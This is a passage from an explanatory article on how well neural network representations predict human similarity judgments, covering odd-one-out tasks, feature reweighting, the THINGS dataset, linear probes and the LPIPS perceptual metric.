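# Neural networks as predictors of human similarity judgments in vision and speech

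## What are similarity judgments, and how can a network predict them?

A similarity judgment is a person's rating or choice about how alike two or more stimuli are, such as how much a lemon looks like a lime or which of two syllables sounds closer to a third. Psychologists have long collected these judgments as evidence about mental representations, which are people's internal descriptions of things and can't be observed directly. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current image and speech recognition, also build internal descriptions, in the form of lists of numbers that anyone with access to the network can read. A researcher can measure the distance between two lists, treat a short distance as high similarity, and check whether people find the same things alike. Researchers usually call the degree of match representational alignment, which is unrelated to whether a system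 shares human goals or values.

### A space inferred from behaviour

Similarity is useful for studying representations because every rule for how alike pairs of items are corresponds to some representation of the items. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) rely on this in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* to compare people with networks, since they can obtain similarities from both. The idea is much older than the networks. The psychologist Roger Shepard pictured each stimulus as a point in a "psychological space", where two stimuli seem less alike the further apart their points lie. He located the points using multidimensional scaling, which takes a similarity matrix (a table of the similarity of every pair of items in a set) and moves the points until similar items lie close together.

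Shepard's form of the procedure assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, without specifying the shape of the curve. In 1987 he proposed a law for that shape, under which generalization (applying what one has learned about one thing to another) decays exponentially with psychological distance. Each unit of distance removes the same fraction of the remaining strength, so if generalization is 1 at distance zero and 0.37 at distance one, it is 0.14 at distance two and 0.05 at distance three.

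The argument for an exponential can be illustrated with food. An animal eats a berry and falls ill. Other berries of that kind will also be poisonous, but the animal does not know which berries belong to that kind. Shepard calls the part of the space that the kind occupies a "consequential region". The animal knows that this region contains the first berry, but not its size, shape or position. Suppose the space has one dimension and the region has length s. Of all the positions in which the region covers the first berry, a fraction 1 − d/s also cover a second berry at distance d, and none do once d exceeds s. Because the animal does not know s, it has to average that fraction over the possible lengths. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that the result depends remarkably little on the probabilities assigned to different sizes. With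 any reasonable choice, the average falls roughly exponentially with distance, and with the choice that assumes least about size, it falls exactly exponentially.

Shepard found the curve in data on small sets of simple stimuli (geometric shapes, colours, phonemes and Morse code signals). *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested it on photographs, using 605,019 judgments of 120 images each of animals, fruits and vegetables. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. To measure generalization, others read that the animal in one picture had a certain made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other picture was to have it. An exponential curve fitted the data well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. However, similarity and generalization ratings correlated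 at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables, so how alike two vegetables look is a fairly weak guide to what people will infer from one about the other.

Critics of the spatial picture include the psychologist Amos Tversky, who objected that judgments can shift with context and with the order of comparison. The law is also awkward to test because, as Chater and Vitányi point out in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, psychological distance can only be inferred indirectly. Comparisons between people and networks don't need the full law, and most need only judgments that show which pairs of items are closer together than others.

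### Four ways of asking

The most direct method is pairwise rating, in which a participant sees two items and rates their similarity on a numerical scale. Peterson and colleagues used a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar") and collected ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set of 120 images, or 71,400 ratings in total. The number of pairs, (n² − n)/2 for n items, grows roughly as n². The method is also hard for participants, who must turn a vague impression into a number and use the scale consistently. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, warn that a person's reading of the scale may drift over a long session because earlier ratings are no longer in view. Different people may also use the scale differently, which is why Marjieh and colleagues rescaled each participant's generalization ratings before averaging them.

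In the odd-one-out task, participants see three items and pick the one least like the other two, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. They have no scale to interpret. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that people also don't need conscious access to how similar two things are; they only need to be able to choose. The third item provides context that affects which features count. In an example from *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), a tomato shown with milk and a table goes with the milk because both are food. Shown with lipstick and a rock, it might go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both. Averaging over many third items evens out these effects, but the number of possible triplets grows with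 the cube of the number of items.

Arrangement tasks are quicker because moving one picture changes its distance to every picture already on the screen. The participant drags the pictures around so that similar ones end up close together. However, a flat screen can't represent every set of similarities accurately. For example, four items that are all equally unlike one another can't all be placed the same distance apart. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore have people arrange the whole set first and then a series of subsets, which an algorithm picks to spread out items that were crowded together before. In a test with four participants and 12 abstract shapes, repeating the task on another day gave nearly the same distances (a correlation of 0.93), and the results correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with those of two slower methods.

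That test was small, and its conditions were favorable. For words, *The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures* reports a correlation of 0.71 between arrangement distances and pairwise ratings. Each method's reliability was above 0.9, so the two methods measure somewhat different things. Verheyen, White and Storms (2020), in *A comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method*, found that arranging several subsets does not remove the spatial bias.

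Speech researchers mostly use the ABX task, in which the listener hears three recordings and decides whether the last, X, is more like A or B. In the version that Millet and Dunbar (2022) describe in *Do self-supervised speech models develop human-like perception biases?*, A and B differ in exactly one phone, or speech sound. For example, A might be "pap" and B "pip", with X a new recording of "pap". Because X is never the same recording as A or B, the listener has to ignore incidental differences between recordings. Unlike the other three tasks, ABX has a right answer, so researchers can measure an error rate. If listeners often choose wrongly, they perceive the two phones as similar. Researchers can test a model on the same triplets by checking whether its representation of X is closer to its representation of A or of B.

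Measured similarity depends partly on the task used to measure it. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight visual tasks, with 100 online participants for each. For photographs of natural objects, response-time tasks mainly reflected visual features, sorting tasks mainly reflected meaning, and choice tasks reflected both. The differences were smaller for more abstract stimuli. A network may therefore agree well with people on one task and less well on another, and both results could be correct.

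### From a picture to a vector

A photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network processes these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights set by training, and outputs a new list. A layer's output for a given input is a vector called the network's representation, or embedding, of that input at that layer. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that Peterson and colleagues studied, has 4,096 numbers in its last hidden layer, just before the layer that produces the label. For 120 animal pictures, that gives a table with 120 rows and 4,096 columns.

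Speech models work in much the same way, except that the network outputs a vector for each short slice of a recording. A syllable becomes a sequence of vectors, so comparing two syllables requires aligning their sequences first.

Each layer of a network gives its own set of similarities, so the researcher must choose which layer to use. The choice affects how well the similarities match human ratings. Peterson and colleagues found that in AlexNet, the match improved with depth, peaked at the last hidden layer and fell off at the layers that produce the classification.

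Either the dot product or the cosine can measure how similar two vectors are. The dot product multiplies the vectors' corresponding numbers and adds the results. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a network's layer had only two numbers and produced these vectors: cat (3, 1), dog (2, 2), candelabra (0, 3). The dot product of cat and dog is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Their lengths are √10 and √8, so the cosine is 8/√80, or 0.89. The other cosines in the table are calculated the same way. The last column uses a further formula, the softmax.

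| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Softmax probability, from the cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 8 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| dog and candelabra | 6 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| cat and candelabra | 3 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Cat and dog have the highest cosine, so the candelabra is the odd one out. The dot products give the same answer here, but they don't always. If the candelabra's vector were three times as long, (0, 9), its dot product with dog would rise to 18 and the cat would become the odd one out, but the cosines would not change. Muttenthaler and colleagues use the cosine because in their tests it nearly always predicted human choices at least as well as the dot product.

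People do not all choose alike, so it is useful to predict how their choices will split. The softmax does this by raising the number e to the power of each similarity and dividing by the total:

p(cat and dog go together) = e^0.89 / (e^0.89 + e^0.71 + e^0.32) ≈ 0.42

A probability of 0.42 is low for a triplet on which almost everyone would agree. It is low because cosines range only from −1 to 1, so a softmax over three of them can never give any pair more than about 0.79. Zheng and colleagues used dot products instead, partly so that the model could represent choices that are close to certain. With the dot products above, the probability for cat and dog rises to 0.88.

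### Scoring the match

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model picks the same item as people. The model's pick is the item left out of the pair with the highest similarity, so the accuracy does not depend on the exact probabilities. Random guessing is right a third of the time. The measure needs no fitting to human data, and researchers can compute it from single responses without first collecting judgments on every pair.

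The usual method for ratings or arrangements is representational similarity analysis (RSA). The researcher obtains a representation of each item, computes the similarity or dissimilarity of every pair, and correlates the resulting matrix with a matrix for the same items from another source, such as human ratings. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the procedure for brain data, and it also works for networks. RSA doesn't require the researcher to match individual network units to parts of a human mind, which there is no sensible way to do. For a deep network, the researcher can compute a separate matrix for each layer, as *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* did with 118 images.

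The correlation often uses only ranks (Spearman's correlation), so a rating of 8 need not mean twice as much similarity as a rating of 4. This measure can still be stricter than odd-one-out accuracy. If people rated cat and dog 8, cat and candelabra 2, and dog and candelabra 1, the invented network would get the odd one out right but reverse the order of the last two pairs, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.5.

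Triplet choices can also be used to fill a similarity matrix. The similarity of two objects is the probability that people would group them together, averaged over every possible third object.

### How good could a model be?

Most of the large comparisons for images use one collection, THINGS. It covers 1,854 kinds of object, chosen to represent the concrete, nameable things in American English. The odd-one-out task used one photograph of each. Participants worked online, saw no labels, and were not told what should make an item the odd one out. The first release held 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people. Since 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, the data cover about one in 700 of them.

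No model can match all these responses, because people contradict one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues contrast an easy triplet (cat, dog and candelabra) with one that has no obvious answer (knife, table and candelabra). If 25 people judged each triplet, 24 might agree on the easy one but split 10, 8 and 7 on the hard one. A model gives one answer per triplet, so it would score highest by always giving the most common answer. It would then match 96% of the responses to the easy triplet and 40% of those to the hard one. The average, 68%, would be the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement.

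The THINGS researchers estimated the ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could reach, by collecting 25 responses on each of 1,000 random triplets. They found the share of responses that went to the most popular answer for each triplet, then averaged those shares to get 67.22%, give or take about one point. Chance is 33.3%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

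The estimate runs slightly high, as Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, because it always counts the most popular answer in the sample. Even if 25 people chose at random, that answer would take a little over 40% of the responses on average, not a third. Still, a model can come close to the ceiling. Zheng and colleagues gave each object 49 numbers and adjusted them to predict the human choices as well as possible. On new triplets, the predictions were right 63.7% of the time. However, their method doesn't use the images, so it can't make predictions about an object that nobody has judged, whereas an image network produces a vector for any photograph.

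Hebart and colleagues later enlarged the collection to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. The ceiling was between 67.7% and 68.9% across three separate sets of repeated triplets, so it seems stable. When they showed some participants the same triplet twice, consistency was much higher, at 86%. That figure is an upper bound, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data is probably due to stable differences between people. The ceiling of about 67% applies to models that predict the same answer for everyone.

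## How well do image classifiers predict people's similarity ratings?

Before the THINGS data, the main evidence came from pairwise ratings. In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) compared image classifiers with people on 120 photographs of animals. Two years later, Peterson and colleagues added automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set called "various", each with 120 photographs. More than 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings in total. They compared photographs only within each set, so outside the mixed set the ratings mostly reflect finer distinctions, such as how alike two chairs look.

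The researchers tested four classifiers that were popular at the time: AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. All four had learned to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and none had been trained to judge similarity. For comparison, the researchers included BiGAN, a generative network that had learned to produce images like those in ImageNet without using the category labels, and two older methods of describing a picture, HOG and SIFT. HOG records the directions of edges in each region, and SIFT describes small patches in a form that changes little when the picture is resized or rotated.

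### Raw features

For each pair of photographs, Peterson and colleagues took the dot product of the two vectors from a network's last hidden layer, then correlated these dot products with the average human ratings. They report R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the dot products account for. VGG had the highest R² on every set of photographs.

| Set | VGG, raw features (R²) | Human reliability |
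|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.65 |

An R² of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, which is high for a network never fitted to similarity ratings. The score for fruits is low partly because raters agreed less about fruits than about any other category. Disagreement doesn't explain the low score for furniture, because raters agreed fairly well about which pieces were alike. VGG's features captured less than a third of what they agreed on.

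Most of the classifiers performed similarly. On the animal images in 2016, VGG scored 0.43, GoogLeNet 0.35 and a version of AlexNet 0.32, while HOG and SIFT together explained less than 1% of the variation. VGG scored higher on the same images in 2018, possibly because that analysis first rescaled every feature to the same mean and spread. BiGAN, which learns without labels, matched people's ratings even less well than HOG and SIFT, which might suggest that a network needs labels to agree with people.

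Later work counts against that explanation. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) tested more networks on the same six sets in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*. Barlow Twins, a self-supervised model that learns by matching altered copies of the same picture, did best on the "various" set, but two versions of VGG did best overall, ahead of several newer classifiers.

VGG dates from 2014, but newer networks do not clearly predict these ratings better. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports rank correlations for seven newer models before any adjustment. On the various set, these ranged from 0.09 for a standard ImageNet classifier to 0.48 for the self-supervised DINOv2. VGG's R² of 0.37 equals an ordinary correlation of about 0.61. The comparison is loose because the two groups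 prepared the features and measured correlation differently.

A single score doesn't show what kind of structure is missing, so Peterson and colleagues drew a multidimensional scaling map and a tree from each similarity matrix. They made the tree by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar items first, then joins groups until everything is connected. The human ratings of animals gave tight, well-separated clusters on the map and a sensible taxonomy in the tree, with nine recognizable groups in the 2016 analysis. With VGG's raw features, zebras were still next to other zebras, but the major divisions between kinds of animal were largely gone.

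### Reweighting the features

The necessary features may be present but weighted wrongly. A network that has to separate 1,000 categories needs many features that are irrelevant to someone comparing two animals. Peterson and colleagues tested this by giving each feature its own weight.

Let F be a matrix with one row for each image and one column for each feature. The raw dot products for all pairs are then S = FFᵀ. Adding a matrix W, which has the weights along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gives

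S = FWFᵀ, or for a single pair, s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

Here f_ik is the value of feature k for image i, and w_k is that feature's weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the raw dot product.

In the invented network from the previous section, the vectors were cat (3, 1), dog (2, 2) and candelabra (0, 3). Suppose the first feature measures fur and the second measures how dark the background is. People comparing objects would mostly ignore the background, so let the weights be 1 and 0.25:

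| Pair | Raw dot product | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5 |
| dog and candelabra | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 |
| cat and candelabra | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |

The dark backgrounds in both photographs no longer make the dog and the candelabra look alike. If people rated the three pairs 8, 1 and 2, as in the earlier example, R² would rise from 0.51 to 0.94. The last two pairs would still be in the wrong order. No set of positive weights could fix this, but a negative weight on the second feature could, and the main analysis allowed negative weights.

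Finding the weights is a linear regression, because each weight only multiplies a known number. For cat and dog the known numbers are 6 and 2, so the predicted rating is 6w₁ + 2w₂. With VGG there are 7,140 average ratings per set and 4,096 weights, enough for an ordinary regression to fit much of the noise. Peterson and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ (s_ij − Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk)² + λ Σ_k w_k²

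In this formula, s_ij is the human rating. The second term penalizes large weights, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. The researchers chose λ by six-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into six parts, fitted the weights on five, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. In *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, Kaniuth and Hebart present reweighting as a general way to improve the fit between models, brain data and behaviour.

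### Do the weights work on new pictures?

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how the researchers separate the test data from the fitting data. The scores below are R² values for VGG's features or, in the last column, for the pooled analysis of all the sets.

| Set | Raw | Reweighted, split by pairs | Reweighted, images kept apart | Weights from the other five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
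| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

In the main analysis, the researchers tested the regression on pairs it had not seen. Average R² rose from 0.37 to 0.68, close to human reliability, and the missing clusters and taxonomy returned almost completely. When the researchers shuffled the features as a control, R² never exceeded 0.01, so the regression was not just fitting noise.

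However, holding out pairs doesn't test the regression on new photographs. Each photograph appears in 119 pairs, so if a sixth of the pairs are held out at random, a photograph in a test pair will also have appeared in about 99 of the pairs used for fitting. If the photograph shows an armchair, the regression has already used people's ratings of that armchair against most of the other furniture. With 4,096 weights and only 120 photographs, it can rely on features that happen to distinguish these photographs but may be useless for other armchairs, such as a patterned rug under the armchair. Some ratings can also be predicted from others. If two chairs look nearly identical and one of them is unlike a certain table, the other probably is too.

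Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) raised this problem about the 2016 results in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*. The 2018 paper includes a stricter test in which no photograph appears in both the fitting and the test data. Average R² in that test is 0.49, so about two-fifths of the improvement remains. Furniture drops the most, from 0.67 to 0.35. Part of the drop may be due to having less data to fit. Holding out 20 photographs, for example, leaves 4,950 pairs for fitting and 190 for testing, because the 2,000 pairs that mix the two groups can't be used. The stricter score is still the relevant one for claims about photographs that nobody has rated, while the higher score applies when someone has rated some of the pairs in a set and wants to predict the rest.

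In all 30 combinations, weights fitted on one image set did worse on another than no weights at all. Weights fitted on animals gave an R² of 0.17 on automobiles, compared with 0.51 for the raw features, and 0.02 on furniture. Truong and colleagues offer a likely reason. They removed VGG's 512 feature maps (the outputs of its last set of image filters) one at a time and measured how much the match with human ratings changed. Maps that mattered for one set usually didn't matter for another, although similar maps mattered for fruits and vegetables. Discarding the unhelpful maps improved predictions on every set, but this test also split the data by pairs.

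Fitting the weights on five sets and testing them on the sixth appears to work much better, with R² between 0.53 and 0.63. The fitting and test sets share no photographs, and Peterson and colleagues describe the test as a strong control. Oddly, though, weights learned without any fruit reach 0.63 on fruit, which is above human reliability (0.57) and far above the 0.36 that weights learned from fruit achieve on new fruit. The scores are also highest for the sets that are hardest in every other analysis and lowest for animals, the easiest. That pattern would make sense if the scores measured performance on the five sets used for fitting, but the paper presents them as predictions of the sixth. Until someone repeats the analysis, the scores are weak evidence that the weights transfer to new sets.

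Muttenthaler and colleagues found better evidence that weights learned from varied objects can transfer. They fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS choices and applied it to Peterson's photographs. For SigLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, the rank correlation on the various set rose from 0.39 to 0.70. The average for the five single-domain sets rose only from 0.33 to 0.43, so learning which broad kinds of object people group together helps much less with predicting how similar they find two vegetables.

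### Predicting which categories are easy to learn

Peterson and colleagues also tested the weights on how easily people learn groups of images. They collected 120 new photographs for each of the six sets and computed their similarities with and without the weights learned from the original photographs. A clustering algorithm then divided each new set into two, three or four groups. If the similarities resemble people's own judgments, the groups should be easy for people to learn.

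The experiment had 2,880 participants, 40 in each of 72 conditions. They saw the photographs one at a time, pressed a key to choose a group and were told whether they were right. They had to guess at first but improved after a few examples of each group. They learned groups based on reweighted VGG features more accurately than groups based on raw VGG features. In one example, reweighting separated primates from four-legged animals and stopped small land animals from being grouped with sea creatures. Groups based on HOG and SIFT features were harder to learn, and even harder after those features were reweighted.

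This is good evidence that the weights capture something beyond the original 120 photographs, since both the pictures and the task were new. But reweighting can make features worse for other purposes. When the researchers used VGG features to sort 1,740 new photographs into 19 kinds of animal in 2016, reweighting lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.89. Features that matter little for judging similarity can still help to tell a cougar from a leopard.

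### Networks compared with category labels

The missing taxonomy suggests that people rely on categories that the networks represent poorly. Jozwik and colleagues tested this more directly with pictures of 92 objects on plain gray backgrounds, including people, animals, fruits and tools. Sixteen participants arranged the pictures on a screen for an hour. Other people listed the objects' visual features, such as "eye", "red" or "curved", and their categories, such as "face" or "animal". Another group checked which labels applied to each picture.

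The researchers built simple models of similarity from these labels. A label adds to the difference between two objects only if it applies to one and not the other. The full models had 120 visual features and 114 categories. The researchers used ridge regression with no negative weights to fit weights for the labels and for each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16. They always tested the weights on objects left out of the fitting.

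The category model predicted the arrangements better than any layer of either network. However, AlexNet's last layer beat all the models based on visual features, and VGG-16's beat all but the most complete one. The only category model that failed used very narrow labels such as "great dane", which apply to too few objects to give much information about the rest. Adding the network's features to the full category model didn't improve its predictions, so the features seem to contain no useful information that the labels lacked.

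The category model needs people to label every new picture, so it can't replace a network. It is more useful for showing what the networks lacked. The task also favoured categories, since all but one of the participants said they had arranged the objects by category. A label such as "animal" would be useless within Peterson's animal set, where it applies to every picture.

The breadth of the image set may also explain why the studies disagree about which layer matches people best. In Peterson's tests, it was AlexNet's last hidden layer, whereas Jozwik and colleagues got the best match from the next layer, which scores the 1,000 categories. They also found that VGG-16 matched people no better than AlexNet did, even though VGG-16's error rate in the ImageNet competition was about half of AlexNet's (7.4% against 15.4%).

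### Richer transformations and fewer dimensions

Peterson's method can change how much each feature counts, but it can't combine features. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, argue that this is too restrictive. A classifier's final step mixes the features of its last hidden layer, so rotating the features into different combinations and adjusting the final step to match would produce the same classifications. There is therefore no strong reason to expect each feature to correspond to something people notice. Filling in the rest of W solves this by adding terms that multiply one feature of the first image by a different feature of the second, but it increases the number of weights for VGG from 4,096 to almost 16.8 million.

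The test used photographs of 16 bird species and 112,784 comparisons in which people had judged which of two birds was more like a third. VGG's raw features predicted 67.8% of the choices, Peterson's method 78.0%, and the richest transformation 90.3%, where chance is 50%. The best version also allowed the similarity of A to B to differ from that of B to A, as Tversky had argued it does in human judgments.

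The 90.3% score has the same weakness as Peterson's higher scores, because the new test comparisons used birds that had already appeared in training. Every method became less accurate when Attarian and colleagues held out whole photographs, but the ranking stayed the same, so richer transformations still helped with unfamiliar photographs.

Researchers can also combine features to study how many dimensions people's judgments require. In *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) compressed each image's 4,096 VGG features into a short list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two images' lists predicted their similarity rating. If B is the compression matrix, then W = BᵀB, and the number of rows in B is the number of dimensions.

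Six dimensions gave an R² of 0.60 on the animals and 0.49 on the various set, and performance levelled off after about 10 to 20 dimensions. The compression lost surprisingly little information. With 64 dimensions, the scores were slightly below those of Peterson's 4,096 separate weights with images kept apart (0.64 against 0.74 for animals, 0.33 against 0.35 for furniture).

Short lists are much easier to interpret. With two dimensions, the animals split into primates and everything else. With six, the tree also separated birds, rodents, wild cats, grazing animals, and reptiles and amphibians. In the various set, the main dimension ran from inanimate objects to dogs and humans, and another separated natural things from artificial ones. The trees based on raw features lacked broad divisions like these, so the information was already in VGG's features but carried too little weight.

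In a longer paper with the same title, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023) tested whether the 120 photographs needed few dimensions only because the set was small. They replaced the human ratings with similarities computed from the network, which let them use more images, and the number of dimensions needed did not grow much. Variety probably matters more than the number of images. Zheng and colleagues used 49 dimensions for the much more varied THINGS objects, so six may be enough for animals but not for everything people can recognize.

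## Do more capable vision models agree with people more?

"More capable" can mean that a vision model names objects more accurately, has more parameters (adjustable weights), learned from more data or came out later. Agreement with people rises with some of these but not others, and it also depends on what people are judging. The most common measure of capability is ImageNet accuracy, the share of test photographs for which a model's first choice among 1,000 labels is correct. AlexNet gets about 57% right, and by 2022 the best models got more than 90%.

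### Judgments about different objects

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared nearly 80 networks with people's odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset, measuring each network's capability by its ImageNet accuracy and number of parameters. The networks included AlexNet, many later ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised models, image-text models such as CLIP (which learn to match pictures with captions), and ViT-G, a very large vision transformer trained on about three billion labelled photographs.

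Neither measure predicted agreement with people. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. AlexNet picked the same item as people on 50.5% of triplets and ViT-G on 53.9%, although ViT-G's ImageNet accuracy is more than 30 points higher. Many of the models in between agreed with people less often than AlexNet did. ViT-L/16, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, classifies 75% of the photographs correctly but agreed with people on 37% of triplets, not far above chance.

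The triplet format doesn't explain why better classifiers are no better at matching people's choices, because they are better at finding the odd one out when category labels determine the answer. The researchers tested this with 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures. Each triplet had two pictures from one broad category (such as vehicles) and a third from another. On these triplets, odd-one-out accuracy correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.70. The results with human judgments were similar for two sets of photographs, of 118 and 144 images, that people had arranged on a screen.

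### What a linear probe recovers

A network might contain the information people use but give it too little weight, as VGG did with Peterson's animals. The researchers therefore fitted a linear probe, a matrix W that reweights and mixes a network's features before the comparison. The similarity of images i and j becomes the dot product of Wx_i and Wx_j, where x_i and x_j are the network's representations of the images. They fitted W to maximize the probability of people's choices under the softmax, with a penalty on large weights.

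They fitted each probe's W to triplets drawn from two-thirds of the objects and tested it on triplets from the other third, discarding triplets that mixed the two groups. That left about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing. Because each probe was tested on new objects, these scores don't have the weakness of Peterson's main analysis.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy, raw | Odd-one-out accuracy, with probe |
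|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-13 | 69.9% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard objective | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50, cosine objective | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

With the probe, the image-text models and ViT-G all reached roughly 60 to 61.5%, ahead of every network trained on ImageNet. This suggests that CLIP's low score without the probe was mostly due to how it weighted its features. ViT-G got about 82% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.2%.

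Like Zheng and colleagues' method, VICE fits numbers to each object from people's choices alone, and it reaches about 64%. The comparison favours VICE because, unlike the probes, it has used people's choices about the objects in the test triplets. The gap of about three points may therefore overstate what the networks lack.

More data of the same kind may not close the gap. The image-text models were trained on 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet their probed scores differed by little more than a point. Across all the networks, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was still only about 0.2.

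### Separating the objective from the architecture

The networks came from many sources and differed in several ways at once, so an overall correlation can't show why some agree with people more than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore compared networks within groups whose members differed in only one respect.

To isolate the effect of architecture, one comparison used 16 networks with different designs that had all learned ImageNet with the same objective, the formula that scores a network's outputs during training. Their ImageNet accuracy varied by about nine points, from 71.7% to 80.8%, but their odd-one-out accuracy with the probe varied by only about one point, from 55.0% to 56.1%.

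One comparison used only ResNet-50 models to isolate the effect of the training objective. Their ImageNet accuracies were all between 76.9% and 78.2%, but their agreement with people varied much more. A version trained with label smoothing, which treats the correct label as slightly less than certain, had a raw score of 45.8%. A version that classifies by the angle between vectors had a raw score of 52.8%, perhaps partly because the odd-one-out test also compares angles. With the probe, that version scored 56.7%, while one trained to minimize squared error scored 49.9%.

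The training objective also matters for self-supervised networks. SimCLR learns to give altered copies of one picture similar representations and different pictures dissimilar ones. Barlow Twins, which uses only the matching copies, classifies ImageNet better, but SimCLR agrees with people more, with or without the probe. Two older methods, which solve jigsaw puzzles or detect rotated pictures, scored just under 40% without the probe.

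The effect of training data is harder to isolate, but some networks share an architecture and differ in the data they were trained on. ViT-B/16 scored 50.5% with the probe after training on ImageNet and 56.5% after training on the larger ImageNet-21K. For the bigger ViT-L/16, the extra data made almost no difference (51.4% and 51.3%). The images in EcoSet were chosen to produce more human-like vision models, but networks trained on them agreed with people less than the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

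### Judgments about altered versions of one picture

In THINGS, the pictures always show different kinds of object. Engineers who compress, sharpen or enlarge images instead need to know how different a processed picture looks from the original. Comparing pixels measures this poorly, because blurring changes most pixel values only slightly, but people notice it immediately.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared the pictures inside a network instead. Their metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), takes the outputs of several layers, usually five. Each layer outputs a grid with one vector for each position in the picture. LPIPS scales every vector to length 1, subtracts the vectors at matching positions, weights the differences and squares them. It then averages over the positions and adds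 up the layers:

d = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖c_l ⊙ (u_lp − v_lp)‖²

Here u_lp and v_lp are the scaled vectors for the two pictures at position p in layer l, N_l is the number of positions, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The list c_l has one weight for each feature. If all the weights are 1, the result depends only on cosines. For example, scaling the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2) to length 1 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.71, 0.71). Their squared distance is 0.21, which equals 2 × (1 − 0.894), where 0.894 is their cosine.

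To test the metric, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments in a dataset called BAPPS. People saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, compression and errors from image-processing software. The patches were small so that people would attend to visual detail rather than what the picture showed. In a second test, people saw two patches for one second each and decided whether they were identical. Metrics that did well on one test did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

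Without any fitting to these judgments, AlexNet scored 68.9%, the small network SqueezeNet 68.6% and VGG 67.0%. Guessing gives 50%, and three standard formulas that use no network scored between 63.1% and 63.8%. An untrained network did little better than the formulas, so the networks' higher scores depend on training. That training doesn't need labels, because BiGAN, which was trained without them, did about as well here as the classifiers, even though it had matched Peterson's animal ratings worse than HOG and SIFT.

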